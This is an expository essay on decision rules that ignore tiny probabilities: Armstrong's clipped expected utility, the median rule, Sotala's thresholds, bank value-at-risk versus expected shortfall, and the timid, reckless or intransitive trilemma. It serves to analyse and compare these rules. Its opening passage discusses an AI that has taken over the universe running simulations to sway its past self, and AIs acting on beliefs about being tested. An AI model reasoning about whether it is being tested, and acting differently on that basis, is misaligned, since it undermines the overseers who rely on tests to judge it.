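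A commenter pointed out that an AI that had taken over the universe could also run simulations, in which young AIs get what they want without sparing anyone. Its past self would then be less likely to think that humans were testing it. If humans have a 1 per cent chance of winning and would run a million simulations, the AI could reduce its past self's credence in a human test to 0.001 by running about ten million of its own. Matolcsi replied that most of the resources would go to the rewards, and that humans who care about Earth would offer larger rewards than an AI that values Earth no more than any other planet. Larger rewards wouldn't sway Armstrong's agent, so the humans would have to run more simulations.

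How dangerous this is depends partly on whether experience can correct the belief. In *We can imagine two regimes*, the AI alignment researcher Christiano (2015) distinguished a weak form of the problem from a strong one. In the weak form, an AI makes a small number of mistakes because of its beliefs about simulations, and people can limit the damage by correcting each one. Correcting them is still demanding, since every prediction system might make the same mistake at once and keep making it until someone steps in. In the strong form, the AI is perhaps 99.999 per cent sure it is in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of mistakes. Christiano considered this a failure of learning. After wrongly predicting a hundred times that the simulators were about to show themselves, an AI should learn to stop expecting them.

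Yudkowsky questioned whether an AI's belief that it is simulated would be false. If distant superintelligences can influence an AI only when it correctly predicts that they are running millions of copies of it, they have a reason to run those copies, and doing so would use very little of their resources. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would then not remove this one.

Learning from experience helps the paperclip maker even less than it helps an Oracle. A simulation can mislead an Oracle only by departing from what would happen in the real world, so each time an expected departure fails to appear, the Oracle gains evidence that it is not in such a simulation. But if only unsimulated clips count, the paperclip maker fails just as badly in a simulation that never departs from reality, and no experience can be evidence against being in one. A lasting credence of 0.01 that it is simulated,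 far below Christiano's 99.999 per cent, is enough to keep the agent checking for ever.

Matolcsi's own remedy for the Oracle is to weigh probabilities by how much each decision matters. He often thinks he is probably in a simulation, but he acts almost as if his world were real because his choices would matter far more if it were. A cut-off can prevent an agent from doing the same. Suppose an agent with a large goal is 99.999 per cent sure that it is in a simulation. It has two options: the first gains a billion units if its world is real and nothing if it is simulated, while the second gains one unit if its world is simulated and nothing if it is real. A maximiser would choose the first, which has an expected utility of 10,000. If Armstrong's agent applies its cut-off to its current beliefs, it will ignore the one in 100,000 chance that its world is real and choose the second.

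## Many small risks, seatbelts and the median rule

A commenter on *Anti-Pascaline agent* imagined a self-driving car whose software ignores any risk below one in 10,000. The car often overtakes by pulling into the oncoming lane, because the risk of a crash each time is small enough to ignore. The commenter expected a horrific accident after about 10,000 overtakes, or a few years of driving, and asked what could be done about it.

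Suppose each manoeuvre has an independent one in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, just small enough for the car to ignore. The chance of at least one crash in 10,000 manoeuvres is then

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

The car will probably crash, even though it never takes a risk large enough for its software to count.

### Judging each act or the whole policy

The commenter's car judges each manoeuvre separately, whereas Armstrong's agent judges its whole policy. Suppose ε is 0.0001, overtaking safely gains 1 unit of utility, and a crash loses 100,000 units and leaves the car unable to drive again.

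| Dangerous manoeuvres | Chance of a crash | Total value if judged one at a time | Clipped expected utility of the whole policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | −9 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 2 | −18 | −18 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 10,000 | −57,000 | −57,000 |

An agent that judges each overtaking manoeuvre separately will overtake at every opportunity. Armstrong's agent counts the risk as soon as a policy includes two manoeuvres, so it will overtake exactly once in its life, whereas a maximiser would never overtake.

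The agent has to stick to that choice. Once it has overtaken safely, the risk is in the past, so one more manoeuvre would again fit within the cut-off. A car that replanned after every journey could therefore plan just one more dangerous manoeuvre each time and end up making 10,000 of them.

On real roads, the agent might be as careful as a maximiser from the start. If ordinary driving already gives the car a 0.001 chance of an equally bad crash during its life, the lower bound is the utility of a crash, and any further chance of crashing counts in full. The same effect that made the agent easier to mug when it already had some chance of an enormous payoff makes it drive better here.

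If a car lacks the computing power to compare whole policies, its designers could give each manoeuvre a share of the total allowance, as Armstrong's agent does for a subagent that expects many offers. For 10,000 manoeuvres, the cut-off for each would be one in 100 million.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* (2025), an essay on whether we may ignore small probabilities, finds the same problem in an argument about seatbelts. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill pointed out that driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million chance of death, and that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seatbelt. But the same distance can be split into 500 one-mile trips, each with a risk of about two in a billion. Someone who ignored risks below one in 100 million would wear a seatbelt for the long drive but not for any of the short ones. The essay recommends adding up the risks first and adopting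 one policy for the total, which it puts at about 1 in 100 over a lifetime. That figure must come from a higher estimate of the danger, since at one in a million per 500 miles, reaching it would take five million miles. Even at the lower rate, someone who drives 600,000 miles has a risk of 0.0012, which is too large to ignore if ε is 0.001.

It is less clear whose risks belong in the total. Suppose a million cars run the same software, and each has a lifetime crash risk of 0.00009 that its owner could remove at little expense. With ε at 0.0001, an agent that considers only its own car ignores the risk, although about 90 of the cars will crash. Under the essay's proposal, people could also pool their decisions, so that a $10 donation towards preventing a global catastrophe counts as part of everything humanity spends on preventing it. A commenter objected that one person has far more influence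 over their own future seatbelt use than over humanity's strategy. This objection is weaker for the cars, because the software makes the same decision for all of them.

Judging the whole policy does not help with a danger whose total probability is small. Suppose a plan has a one in 2,000 chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, and no other possible outcome is nearly as bad. The expected death toll is four million. With ε set to 0.001, Armstrong's agent would give up nothing to avoid this risk, even if the population were a trillion.

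### A cut-off of one half

In September 2015, questions from the writer Kaj Sotala prompted Armstrong to consider a much simpler rule. In *Median utility rather than mean?* (Armstrong, 2015), the agent again chooses one policy for its whole life, this time the one with the highest median utility. Armstrong wrote that such an agent expects to win, whereas an expected-utility maximiser wins on average.

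The median rule is the extreme case of clipping. As ε rises to one half, the middle of the distribution shrinks to nothing, and the formula for clipped expected utility reduces to ½·q(0.5) + ½·q(0.5), which is the median. Outcomes with a total probability below one half may then have no effect on the agent's choice. The agent turns down Pascal's muggers unless it expects a huge number of independent ones, about 7 × 10^14 if each has a 10^−15 chance of being honest.

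To find the median, the agent only has to rank the possible outcomes from worst to best. Unlike with other cut-offs, it doesn't have to decide how much better one outcome is than another. In *Quantile Maximization*, the economist Marzena Rostek develops a theory of agents that choose by the median or any other quantile. She counts needing only a ranking among the model's main attractions, along with its resistance to extreme values.

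In the LessWrong post *Against Expected Utility*, Houshalter defends the median rule. Houshalter argues that maximising expected utility does best over infinitely many bets, but real agents make finitely many, so they should want the method that does best most often, and takes this to be maximising the median. But a policy with a higher median can do worse most of the time. Suppose three states of the world are equally likely, and one policy yields 5, 5 and 0 in them while another yields 6, 4 and 1. The first has the higher median, 5 against 4, but the second does better in two of the three states.

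### The seatbelt example

Armstrong tested the median rule on a choice it seems to get badly wrong. Suppose each car journey carries an independent 1/Ω chance of a death that a seatbelt would prevent, where Ω is a large number, and that buckling up is a trivial nuisance. Someone who makes fewer than Ω/2 journeys and never wears a seatbelt has a less than one-half chance of dying this way. Their median outcome is to survive without the nuisance, so the rule recommends never wearing a seatbelt. If Ω is a million and they make 400,000 journeys, following the rule gives them a 33 per cent chance of death.

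Armstrong called this result ridiculous but blamed it on considering seatbelts alone. People also choose whether to look before crossing the road, whether to smoke, whether to pick fights with co-workers and whether to run around blindfolded. Suppose a person faces three million such choices in a lifetime, each with a one in a million chance of death if they take no precaution. Someone who never took precautions would have a 95 per cent chance of dying, so the median outcome would be death. A median maximiser has to take precautions in most cases to bring that chance below one half.

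Armstrong estimated that the agent would skip about Ω/2 precautions, or 500,000. The exact limit is about 693,000, because some of the risks would fall on people who were already dead. The agent therefore takes precautions 77 per cent of the time. If it faced 30 million choices, it would take them nearly 98 per cent of the time. Its individual decisions look much like a maximiser's, but it still accepts a chance of death just under one half. Armstrong's earlier agent, with ε at 0.001, would skip only about 1,000 precautions and accept a one in 1,000 chance of death.

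The median rule gives a better result if the agent also wants to avoid injury. For its median outcome to be a life without injury, the agent has to keep the chance of injury or death below one half. Suppose the same careless acts cause a hundred light injuries for every death. Keeping the combined chance just below one half then keeps the chance of death to about 0.7 per cent.

The commenter AlexMennen replied that this works only if the same precautions prevent both. Given a choice between a 49 per cent chance of death and a 49 per cent chance of a light injury, all else equal, the median rule ranks the two equally. It also gives house insurance no value, because losing a house is a bad outcome even with a payout, and improving outcomes that stay in the bottom half doesn't change the median. Armstrong answered that all of a person's financial decisions have to be considered together. That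 helps if the decisions together change the median outcome, but a person who buys no insurance may still have a median outcome in which the house never burns down.

An agent with a smaller cut-off still ignores some risks, but fewer of them. With ε at 0.001, Armstrong's earlier agent would value insurance against a fire with a probability of 0.002, but not against one with a probability of 0.0008 if nothing else comparably bad was likely.

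AlexMennen's deeper complaint was that the median rule can't distinguish an isolated seatbelt decision from a mugging. Both offer a tiny chance of a large benefit for a small sacrifice, and an agent following the rule refuses both. There are good reasons to wear the belt and ignore the mugger, but the rule isn't based on any of them, so its correct answer about the mugger is no evidence that it will be right in other cases.

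### When the median is close to the mean

Armstrong's defence rests on a general fact about averages. For a policy whose utility X has mean μ, median m and standard deviation σ,

|μ − m| ≤ E|X − m| ≤ E|X − μ| ≤ σ.

The difference between the mean and the median can't exceed the average distance from the median. That distance can't exceed the average distance from the mean, because no point has a smaller average distance than the median. The standard deviation is at least as large as the average distance from the mean, because it squares the distances before averaging them. Armstrong first used the standard deviation, σ, as his bound, then switched to the mean absolute deviation, E|X − μ|, which is tighter and exists whenever the mean does.

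The bound also limits how much a median maximiser can lose. If the policy it chooses and the policy with the highest mean both have a mean absolute deviation of at most D, the mean of its chosen policy is within 2D of the highest possible. When an agent faces many independent gambles of similar size, the total gain grows in proportion to the number of gambles, but the deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so the loss becomes small relative to the total gain.

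In the comments on *Median utility rather than mean?*, Armstrong illustrated this with repeated bets. Suppose each bet costs 10p and has a 20 per cent chance of paying £1. A median maximiser offered three or fewer bets refuses them all, since it is more likely than not to win nothing. If it can make four, the chance of at least one win is 59 per cent and the median gain is 60p, so it makes all four. It stops at four even if eight are available, because the extra bets would cost money without raising the median number of wins. With nine available, it makes all nine. Armstrong showed that in bets of this kind, the median rule's expected loss compared with maximising the mean is less than £1, however many bets there are.

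The bound gives no such assurance about a mugging. A 10^−15 chance of 10^18 units has a mean of 1,000 and a median of 0, with a mean absolute deviation of about 2,000 and a standard deviation of about 32 billion. With deviations this large, an agent that maximizes the mean can pay the mugger while one that maximizes the median refuses, which is the difference Armstrong wanted here.

### Ponies and paperclips

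The same disagreement is alarming when the improbable outcome is a disaster. A commenter called Lumifer proposed a policy with three possible results: one pony, two ponies, or the conversion of the universe into paperclips. If they are equally likely, the median outcome is one pony, even though there is a one-in-three chance that the universe becomes paperclips.

Armstrong conceded the point but said that the argument about convergence still applied when there were more options. Lumifer answered that convergence isn't guaranteed for distributions with very heavy tails. A simpler difficulty is that an agent can average its gains and losses over many bets only if it survives to make them, and nobody makes further choices after the universe has become paperclips. More decisions help if they raise the total chance of that outcome above one half, but not if the agent faces the danger only once.

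Armstrong had suggested one remedy in the post, adding imaginary choices to the real ones when a rare event seems especially good or bad. Two imaginary rounds of Lumifer's gamble would be enough, because the chance of avoiding paperclips both times is only 44 per cent, so the median outcome would be the end of the universe. But imagining enough muggings would also make the agent pay the mugger. An agent that imagines facing every gamble 693 times will notice a danger once its probability exceeds about 0.001, so choosing the number of repetitions is much like choosing ε.

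The next day, in *Mean of quantiles* (Armstrong, 2015), Armstrong proposed a compromise between the median and the mean. The agent would average the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile, or more generally the points that divide the distribution into n equal parts. As n increases, the result approaches the mean if there is one, and for large enough n the agent pays the mugger again. One commenter pointed out that trimming already covers this range, since discarding nothing gives the mean and discarding 50 per cent from each end gives the median. Clipping also moves from the mean to the median as ε goes from zero to one half, so the agent Armstrong had described in March was already such a compromise.

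Lumifer asked what would make one compromise better than another. Houshalter replied that the answer was somewhat subjective, and that one should look for the rule that best matches the behaviour people want.

### How small should the cut-off be?

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, Sotala's attempt at a less subjective answer, starts from the idea that a 10 per cent chance of a dollar is worth ten cents because ten such chances bring in a dollar on average. A mugger's offer may never average out like this. If someone accepted one deal a second for 60 years, each with a 10^−21 chance of creating 10^100 happy lives, they would make about 1.9 billion deals, and the chance that none ever succeeded would be 0.999999999998. Kosonen similarly argues that maximising expected utility is the best policy in the long run only if suitable gambles come up often enough.

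Sotala proposed ignoring a probability if one would expect it to pay off less than once over a lifetime. In Sotala's example, an agent has 1,000 units of time and three possible actions. One action offers a payoff based on Graham's number, which is far larger than the number of people Yudkowsky's mugger threatened.

| Action | Time needed | Chance of paying off | Expected utility per attempt | Expected payoffs in a lifetime | Lifetime value under Sotala's rule |
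|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 10^−14 | 10^(Graham's number) | 3 × 10^−12 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1/100 | 20 | 2 | 4,000 |

The agent should always choose C. But if it had only 400 units of time, C would be expected to pay off 0.8 times, so the rule would ignore C and recommend A. Sotala thought it made some sense for the threshold to depend on life expectancy, since people in constant danger have little use for long shots such as being frozen for future revival. A commenter found this an odd basis for rationality, because it makes the right choice depend on whether frozen years count as part of one's life.

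Sotala also realised that a threshold of one expected payoff was too high, because most people who never wear a seatbelt don't die in a crash. The proposal therefore includes a parameter, R, that sets how small the expected number of payoffs must be before the agent ignores the possibility. Sotala admitted to being stuck on how to choose R.

R is closely related to ε. If an event happens R times on average, and each occurrence is independent, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − e^(−R). When R is 1, this chance is 63 per cent, so Sotala's first version would ignore even more than the median rule, which corresponds to an R of about 0.69. When R is small, the two parameters are almost equal, so an R of 0.001 gives a cut-off of about 0.001. An agent can turn a lifetime allowance into a threshold for each decision by counting opportunities, but this doesn't determine how large the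 allowance should be.

Commenters found other problems. One imagined that unhealthy food adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. Each risk is negligible on its own, but the chance of getting at least one disease is again 63 per cent. The same commenter noted that a person who lives 80 years would ignore a disaster that strikes every 80.01 years but devote their life to preventing one that strikes every 79.99. Dividing a risk among many diseases wouldn't change Armstrong's bounds, but his agent's choices also change abruptly at the cut-off.

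*Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses which outcomes to add together, comparing two gambles under a threshold of one in a million. Each gamble has two prizes, each with a probability of one in 1.5 million. The first offers ten million units or one unit, and the second offers ten million or nine million. To reject the first gamble but accept the second in place of one unit for certain, the essay adds a rule that only prizes of similar size may be combined. Armstrong's clipping gives the same results without the extra rule. It counts the larger prize in each gamble as no better than the smaller one, so the first gamble is worth about a millionth of a unit and the second is worth 12.

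Another commenter on Sotala's post suggested a cut-off of one in ten billion. The commenter reasoned that, with roughly ten billion people alive, at least one is probably having experiences with no connection to reality, and nobody can be sure they aren't that person. Someone replied that we ignore this possibility because we can't usefully prepare for it, and that we would ignore it even if it were more likely.

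People's behaviour suggests that a cut-off of one in a million would often be too high if applied to single events. Cyclists wear helmets although their chance of death is only about one in a million per 35 miles. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 hours of flight, yet pilots rehearse what to do if one fails just after take-off. The essay on fanaticism questions whether such examples show much about large sacrifices, because wearing a helmet or a seatbelt is hardly any trouble. The risks are also repeated, and with millions of flights a year, even a tiny chance per flight makes an accident somewhere likely. The search for dangerous asteroids is better evidence, since the chance of a collision that would devastate the planet is perhaps one in a million per century, and governments still pay to look for them. An agent with ε at 0.001 would not search for them unless it expected other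 disasters on the same scale.

The anti-Pascaline satisficer makes the choice of cut-off harder. A cut-off of one in ten billion would make it take asteroids seriously, but it could then stop only when the chance that it lacked its ten paperclips was below one in ten billion. Designers could avoid this conflict by clipping only the utility of the paperclips and subtracting the full expected harm to people. The agent could then accept a 0.0005 chance that its paperclips were missing without accepting the same chance of killing someone. But unless the designers also capped the harm, a mugger could threaten the agent with as many deaths as he liked.

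## Bank risk limits that ignore the worst one per cent

Banks have used a lower cut-off much like Armstrong's since the 1990s. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio has only a small, stated probability of exceeding over a given period. If a bank's ten-day value at risk at the 99 per cent level is $10 million, it has a 1 per cent chance of losing more than $10 million in the next ten days. The figure does not measure how much more it could lose. *Why risk is so hard to measure* (Danielsson and Zhou, 2017) traces the measure to JP Morgan in 1993. Regulators adopted it in 1996 to help decide how much capital banks must hold against trading losses.

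### The loss at the cut-off

If ε is 0.01 and utility is profit, Armstrong's lower bound is the bank's value at risk with the sign reversed, because both mark the point that separates the worst 1 per cent of outcomes from the rest. Neither Armstrong nor the regulators make this comparison, but it follows from the two definitions.

A bank tries to make money and uses value at risk to limit how it does so, whereas Armstrong's agent maximises a number that already includes the cut-off. The bank also has no upper cut-off, so it counts its largest possible gains in full.

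Suppose a bank can sell a contract that brings in $5,000 and has a 0.9 per cent chance of costing $1,000,000. The contract loses $4,000 on average, because 5,000 − 0.009 × 1,000,000 = −4,000. But the chance of the loss is below 1 per cent, so the 99 per cent value at risk is −$5,000, which means that the bank still makes a profit at the cut-off. If the bank sells two such contracts and their losses are independent, the chance of at least one loss is

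1 − 0.991² ≈ 0.0179.

This is above 1 per cent, so the loss reappears.

| Position | Expected profit ($) | Clipped expected utility, ε = 0.01 | 99 per cent value at risk ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contract | −4,000 | 5,000 | −5,000 |
| Two independent contracts | −8,000 | −7,919 | 990,000 |
| Two contracts that fail together | −8,000 | 10,000 | −10,000 |

A bank with a limit of $100,000 would allow either contract alone but not both, unless a single event, such as the same company going bankrupt, would trigger both losses. If one event would trigger all the losses, the limit would allow even a hundred contracts, although the bank would then have a 0.9 per cent chance of losing $99.5 million. This kind of limit can therefore favour concentrated bets over diversified ones.

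A bank that maximised its expected profit would refuse all three positions, whatever its limit. The limit matters when the person choosing has other incentives. A trader whose bonus depends on this year's profit has a 99.1 per cent chance of collecting it after selling one contract. Armstrong's agent would make the same choice without a bonus, because it values the contract at 5,000.

### How investors respond to the limit

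Traders who know where the cut-off lies can arrange their losses around it. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) worked out how an investor with no wish to evade such a limit would behave under it. The investor maximises the expected utility of wealth on a fixed date. Markets are complete, meaning the investor can buy or sell insurance against any state of the economy. The only restriction is that the chance of ending below a floor, such as 90 per cent of starting wealth, must not exceed a set probability, such as 1 per cent.

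The best plan divides the future into three cases. In good times the investor behaves much as anyone else would. In moderately bad times the investor holds insurance that keeps wealth exactly at the floor. In the worst times, which have a total probability of exactly 1 per cent, the investor has no insurance. Insurance against the worst times is the most expensive, and the limit depends only on how often losses happen, so leaving those times uncovered is the cheapest way to comply.

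The investor pays for the insurance in the middle region with less wealth in the other two. Large losses are therefore bigger than they would be without the limit, by 1 to 10 per cent in the cases Basak and Shapiro calculated. They also tried limiting the expected size of losses below the floor. Losses in the worst states were often two to ten times as large under value at risk as under this alternative, although they were nearly equal for cautious investors with a three-month horizon.

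Under the value-at-risk limit, an investor close to the edge of the worst region also buys more stock than an unrestricted investor would, in the hope of getting back to the floor. Basak and Shapiro concluded that such investors make falling markets more volatile. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, built on the same model and found that the limits tend to reduce volatility, though with undesirable effects in some cases. The larger losses also depend on the assumptions. In *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, prices can jump suddenly and the investor moves towards insuring every state, which eases the problem.

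Options give a trader a direct way to lower measured risk. A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike, so it pays out when the market price falls below that level. In *Optimal Risk Management Using Options*, Ahn, Boudoukh and colleagues (1999) asked how an institution with a given holding should use options to minimise its value at risk. They found that the best hedge uses a single option, whose strike depends on the distribution of the holding's value, the period and the level of protection, but not on how much the institution spends. In an earlier version of the paper, Ahn and colleagues (1997) also reported that the best strike rises with the percentage of the distribution that the measure covers, so the cut-off determines which losses the institution pays to avoid.

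Buying a put is ordinary insurance, but it becomes dangerous when a trader pays for it by selling insurance against something worse. Suppose a desk will break even unless the market crashes. It has a 1.1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a moderate crash and a 0.9 per cent chance of losing $2 million in a severe one, so its 99 per cent value at risk is $1 million. The desk buys protection that pays $1 million in a moderate crash, at a fair price of $11,000. It raises that money by selling protection that will cost it about $1.22 million in a severe crash.

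The trade cuts the desk's value at risk from $1 million to zero but raises its loss in a severe crash from $2 million to $3.22 million. At fair prices, the trade doesn't change the desk's expected profit. Armstrong's agent, with ε at 0.01, would count the trade as a gain of 20,000 and so would make it.

A bank can also report a value at risk below the true one. Regulators check the reported figure by counting the days on which losses exceed it. A bank with fewer than five such days in 250 stays in the safest (green) zone, and a bank that measures its risk correctly has an 89 per cent chance of staying there. Danielsson and Zhou calculated that with typical returns a bank could understate its risk by at least 5 per cent and still have that chance. A bank can understate its risk by more when extreme losses are more likely relative to ordinary ones, so a bank that wants to understate its risk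 by a fixed amount without getting caught has a reason to choose riskier investments.

These calculations show what would pay, not what banks did. Basak and Shapiro thought their model might help explain the heavy losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, but only if those firms were managing their risk this way. The best evidence from practice comes from the regulators, who concluded after the 2008 financial crisis that their value-at-risk rule had "incentivised banks to take on tail risk", meaning the risk of rare, extreme losses.

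### Averaging the losses beyond the cut-off

That verdict comes from the *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) by the Basel Committee, an international forum of banking supervisors that sets standards for its members to put into law. The Basel Committee (2012) had already proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst outcomes. It chose the worst 2.5 per cent because this would give roughly the same figures as the old measure in ordinary cases. If profits follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero, expected shortfall at 97.5 per cent is 2.34 standard deviations and value at risk at 99 per cent is 2.33.

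The two measures part company when the extremes are unusually bad. In the worst 2.5 per cent of outcomes, the single contract loses $995,000 with probability 0.009 and earns $5,000 the rest of the time. Its expected shortfall is

(0.009 × 995,000 − 0.016 × 5,000) / 0.025 = 355,000.

Two contracts have an expected shortfall of $710,000 whether they are independent or fail together, so a bank no longer gains by concentrating its bets. The desk's trick with options also stops working, because the trade only moves losses around within the worst 2.5 per cent and leaves the desk's expected shortfall at $1.16 million.

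The current international standard, published by the Bank for International Settlements, requires banks that use their own models to calculate expected shortfall daily at the 97.5 per cent level. Governments have been slow to implement the wider reforms. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes a US proposal of 19 March 2026, which follows a first attempt in 2023 and relies less on banks' internal models. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reports that the proposal has no deadline.

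The EU's rules were due to apply in full from January 2027. In June 2026 the European Commission decided to wait three more years to see what the US and Britain would do, according to The Standard's *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*. The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* reports that, unless the European Parliament or the member states objected, a multiplier would for those three years offset the effect on banks that would otherwise need more capital. The Commission was still working on its final reforms in early December. Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, expected it to drop a concession for banks that use the standardised approach, a formula set by regulators.

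Some banks already work under the new rules. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reported that Bank of Montreal and UBS had both chosen the standardised approach over their own models. Standard-setters now favour expected shortfall, but it has yet to replace value at risk in much of the world's banking.

### The case for stopping at the cut-off

Value at risk ignores how large the worst losses are, which causes its faults but also gives it an advantage. If the loss on the single contract were $3 million instead of $1 million, its value at risk would stay at −$5,000, while its expected shortfall would rise from $355,000 to $1,075,000. That is a serious failure if the bank knows the loss would be $3 million, but if the figure is a guess, a measure that doesn't depend on it is more reliable.

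Suppose a Pascal's mugger persuades the bank's analysts that there is one chance in 10^15 of a loss of $10^18. The bank's value at risk does not change, because it ignores such improbable losses, but its expected shortfall rises by $40,000 (10^−15 × 10^18 / 0.025). If the analysts add three more zeros to the imagined loss, the increase is $40 million. A regulator who relies on expected shortfall therefore needs some other way of rejecting such stories.

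Estimates from real markets have a milder form of the problem, because extreme losses are rare and a few of them can dominate an average. Danielsson and Zhou compared value at risk and expected shortfall, both at the 99 per cent level, using US stock returns from 1926 to 2014. With 5,000 days of data, the margin of error was 0.84 to 1.20 times the estimate for value at risk and 0.80 to 1.24 times for expected shortfall. With only 300 days, the standard error was larger for value at risk. But in simulations with very frequent extreme losses and 300 days of data, estimates ranged from 0.61 to 2.46 times the true figure for value at risk and from 0.42 to 3.42 times for expected shortfall.

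The Basel Committee expected its 97.5 per cent expected shortfall to give more stable results than the old measure. Danielsson and Zhou's theory predicts less stable results for returns like those of every stock in their sample. Expected shortfall is also harder to check against actual losses, and they saw little practical reason to prefer it except that it is harder to manipulate.

How much that exception matters depends on whether anyone is looking for ways round the cut-off. Ignoring rare losses may do little harm if they arrive by chance and nobody can estimate their size, but it matters more if traders can deliberately create losses with a probability just below 1 per cent. Danielsson and Zhou suggest that a bank should keep its traders from knowing how it measures their risk, although regulators can't do the same because their rules are public. Armstrong's agent can't hide the cut-off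 from its own search either, because it applies the cut-off to the plans it is searching through. With ε at 0.01, the agent will rate a plan higher if it moves a loss from the middle of the distribution into the worst 1 per cent, even if the loss becomes a thousand times larger.

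## What a cut-off costs in consistency

Banks can replace value at risk with expected shortfall, but every replacement for Armstrong's rule has faults of its own. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of valuing gambles is timid, reckless or intransitive. A timid agent sometimes refuses an increase in a payoff, however large, because it would slightly lower the probability of getting the payoff. A reckless agent will give up any sure gain for a chance, however small, of a large enough gain. An intransitive agent may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

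### Timid, reckless or intransitive

The proof starts with a payoff that the agent is certain to get. Unless the agent is timid, it will always prefer some slightly less likely gamble with a large enough payoff. A long enough series of such swaps brings the probability as close to zero as we like. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it must prefer the last gamble to the certain payoff, which makes it reckless.

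The devil's tickets form a series like this, since each swap multiplies the years of life by ten and cuts the chance of receiving them by a thousandth. The table gives the values for a maximiser, for Armstrong's agent with ε at 0.001, and for a maximiser whose utility stops rising at 1,000. All three count a year as one unit of utility.

| Swaps | Years of life | Chance | Expected utility | Clipped expected utility | Expected utility, capped at 1,000 |
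|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 | 997 | 997 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 9,960 | 9,960 | 996 |
| 6,904 | 10^6,904 | 0.0010003 | about 10^6,901 | about 10^6,901 | 1.0003 |
| 6,905 | 10^6,905 | 0.0009993 | about 10^6,902 | 0 | 0.9993 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 2 × 10^−22 | about 2 × 10^49,978 | 0 | 2 × 10^−19 |

The ordinary maximiser takes every swap, so it is reckless. The capped maximiser stops after three swaps and Armstrong's agent after 6,904, so both are timid. Armstrong's agent can't be intransitive, because it ranks policies by a single number. An intransitive agent could welcome every swap and still prefer the first ticket to the last, but then the devil could sell the first ticket back to it and start over.

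Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity, which may sound like ordinary caution, has strange results. In one example, a raffle has a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. The organisers can change it so that a win saves ten times as many lives 99 per cent of the time, and one life fewer the rest of the time. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one, which again looks like an improvement. After a thousand changes, a win saves 10^1,003 lives 99 per cent of the time and otherwise none. Anyone who welcomes every change must therefore accept a slightly smaller chance of saving anyone in return for the larger number, so a timid agent has to object to at least one of the changes.

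Armstrong's agent objects to the first change if the probabilities are close to its cut-off. Suppose a raffle has a 0.0015 chance of saving 1,000 lives, each worth one unit. A change would make it save 10,000 lives with probability 0.0009 and 999 with probability 0.0006. Saving 10,000 lives is too improbable to count, so the agent treats every win as saving 999. The raffle's value falls from 1.5 to 1.4985, and the agent refuses the change, even though it would save ten times as many people in three out of five wins and only one fewer in the other two.

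Events that the agent can't influence can also reverse its choices. Suppose there is a probability of exactly 0.001 that a million people will come to exist in a distant galaxy, whatever the agent does. If they do, the agent can arrange for 10^18 more people to exist nearby. Alternatively, it can create a million people with a probability of 10^−15, in a case where the distant galaxy stays empty. The first plan offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability. But it leaves the total chance of any extra people existing at exactly 0.001, which the agent ignores, while the second plan raises that chance just above the cut-off. The agent therefore values the first plan at 0 and the second at about 1,000 units.

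Timidity looks even worse when applied to losses. Armstrong's agent would accept a 0.0009 chance of a billion deaths to avoid a 0.0011 chance of a single death, a kind of preference that Beckstead and Thomas find especially hard to defend.

Recklessness also causes problems. A maximiser that has won a prize in the St Petersburg game will pay to exchange it for another game, because every prize is finite and the game's expected utility is infinite. It therefore values the game above every result the game can have. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless agent with transitive preferences faces a similar problem, provided it never ranks a gamble below another that turns out no better in any case. A reckless agent of this kind will also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff. Armstrong's agent, by contrast, values the game at 11 units, so it would keep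 a prize of 16.

### Rounding single outcomes or cutting the tails

Some objections to ignoring small probabilities apply only to one way of doing it. In a 1714 letter that Beckstead and Thomas cite, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very improbable cases as impossible. This simple rule would treat every possible length of a random lifespan as impossible, because each exact length is very improbable.

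Pruss (2022) considers an amendment under which the agent ignores improbable outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold. In Pruss's game, the player receives a random whole number of dollars from −1 to some large number. If the largest prize is $9,998, each of the 10,000 results has a probability of 0.0001. With a threshold of 0.001, the agent may ignore ten of them, but Pruss points out that the amendment doesn't determine which ten. Armstrong's rule does determine which results to adjust, since it counts the ten smallest as $9 and the ten largest as $9,988, which leaves the average at $4,998.50.

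Kosonen found that rounding outcomes one at a time can even favour the worse of two gambles. Suppose the agent ignores probabilities below 0.03 and can choose between these:

| Gamble | Chance of $100 | Chance of $10 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

B is better because it replaces some of A's chance of $10 with a chance of $100. But an agent that rounds the chance of $100 down to zero chooses A, because it sees only that A is more likely to pay $10. With ε at 0.03, Armstrong's agent counts the $100 as $10 and values both gambles at $5.10, so it is indifferent between them.

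### Improvements that make no difference

Armstrong's agent can be indifferent between two policies even when one is worse in some states and better in none. It never strictly prefers the worse policy, because improving an outcome can't lower a policy's clipped expected utility.

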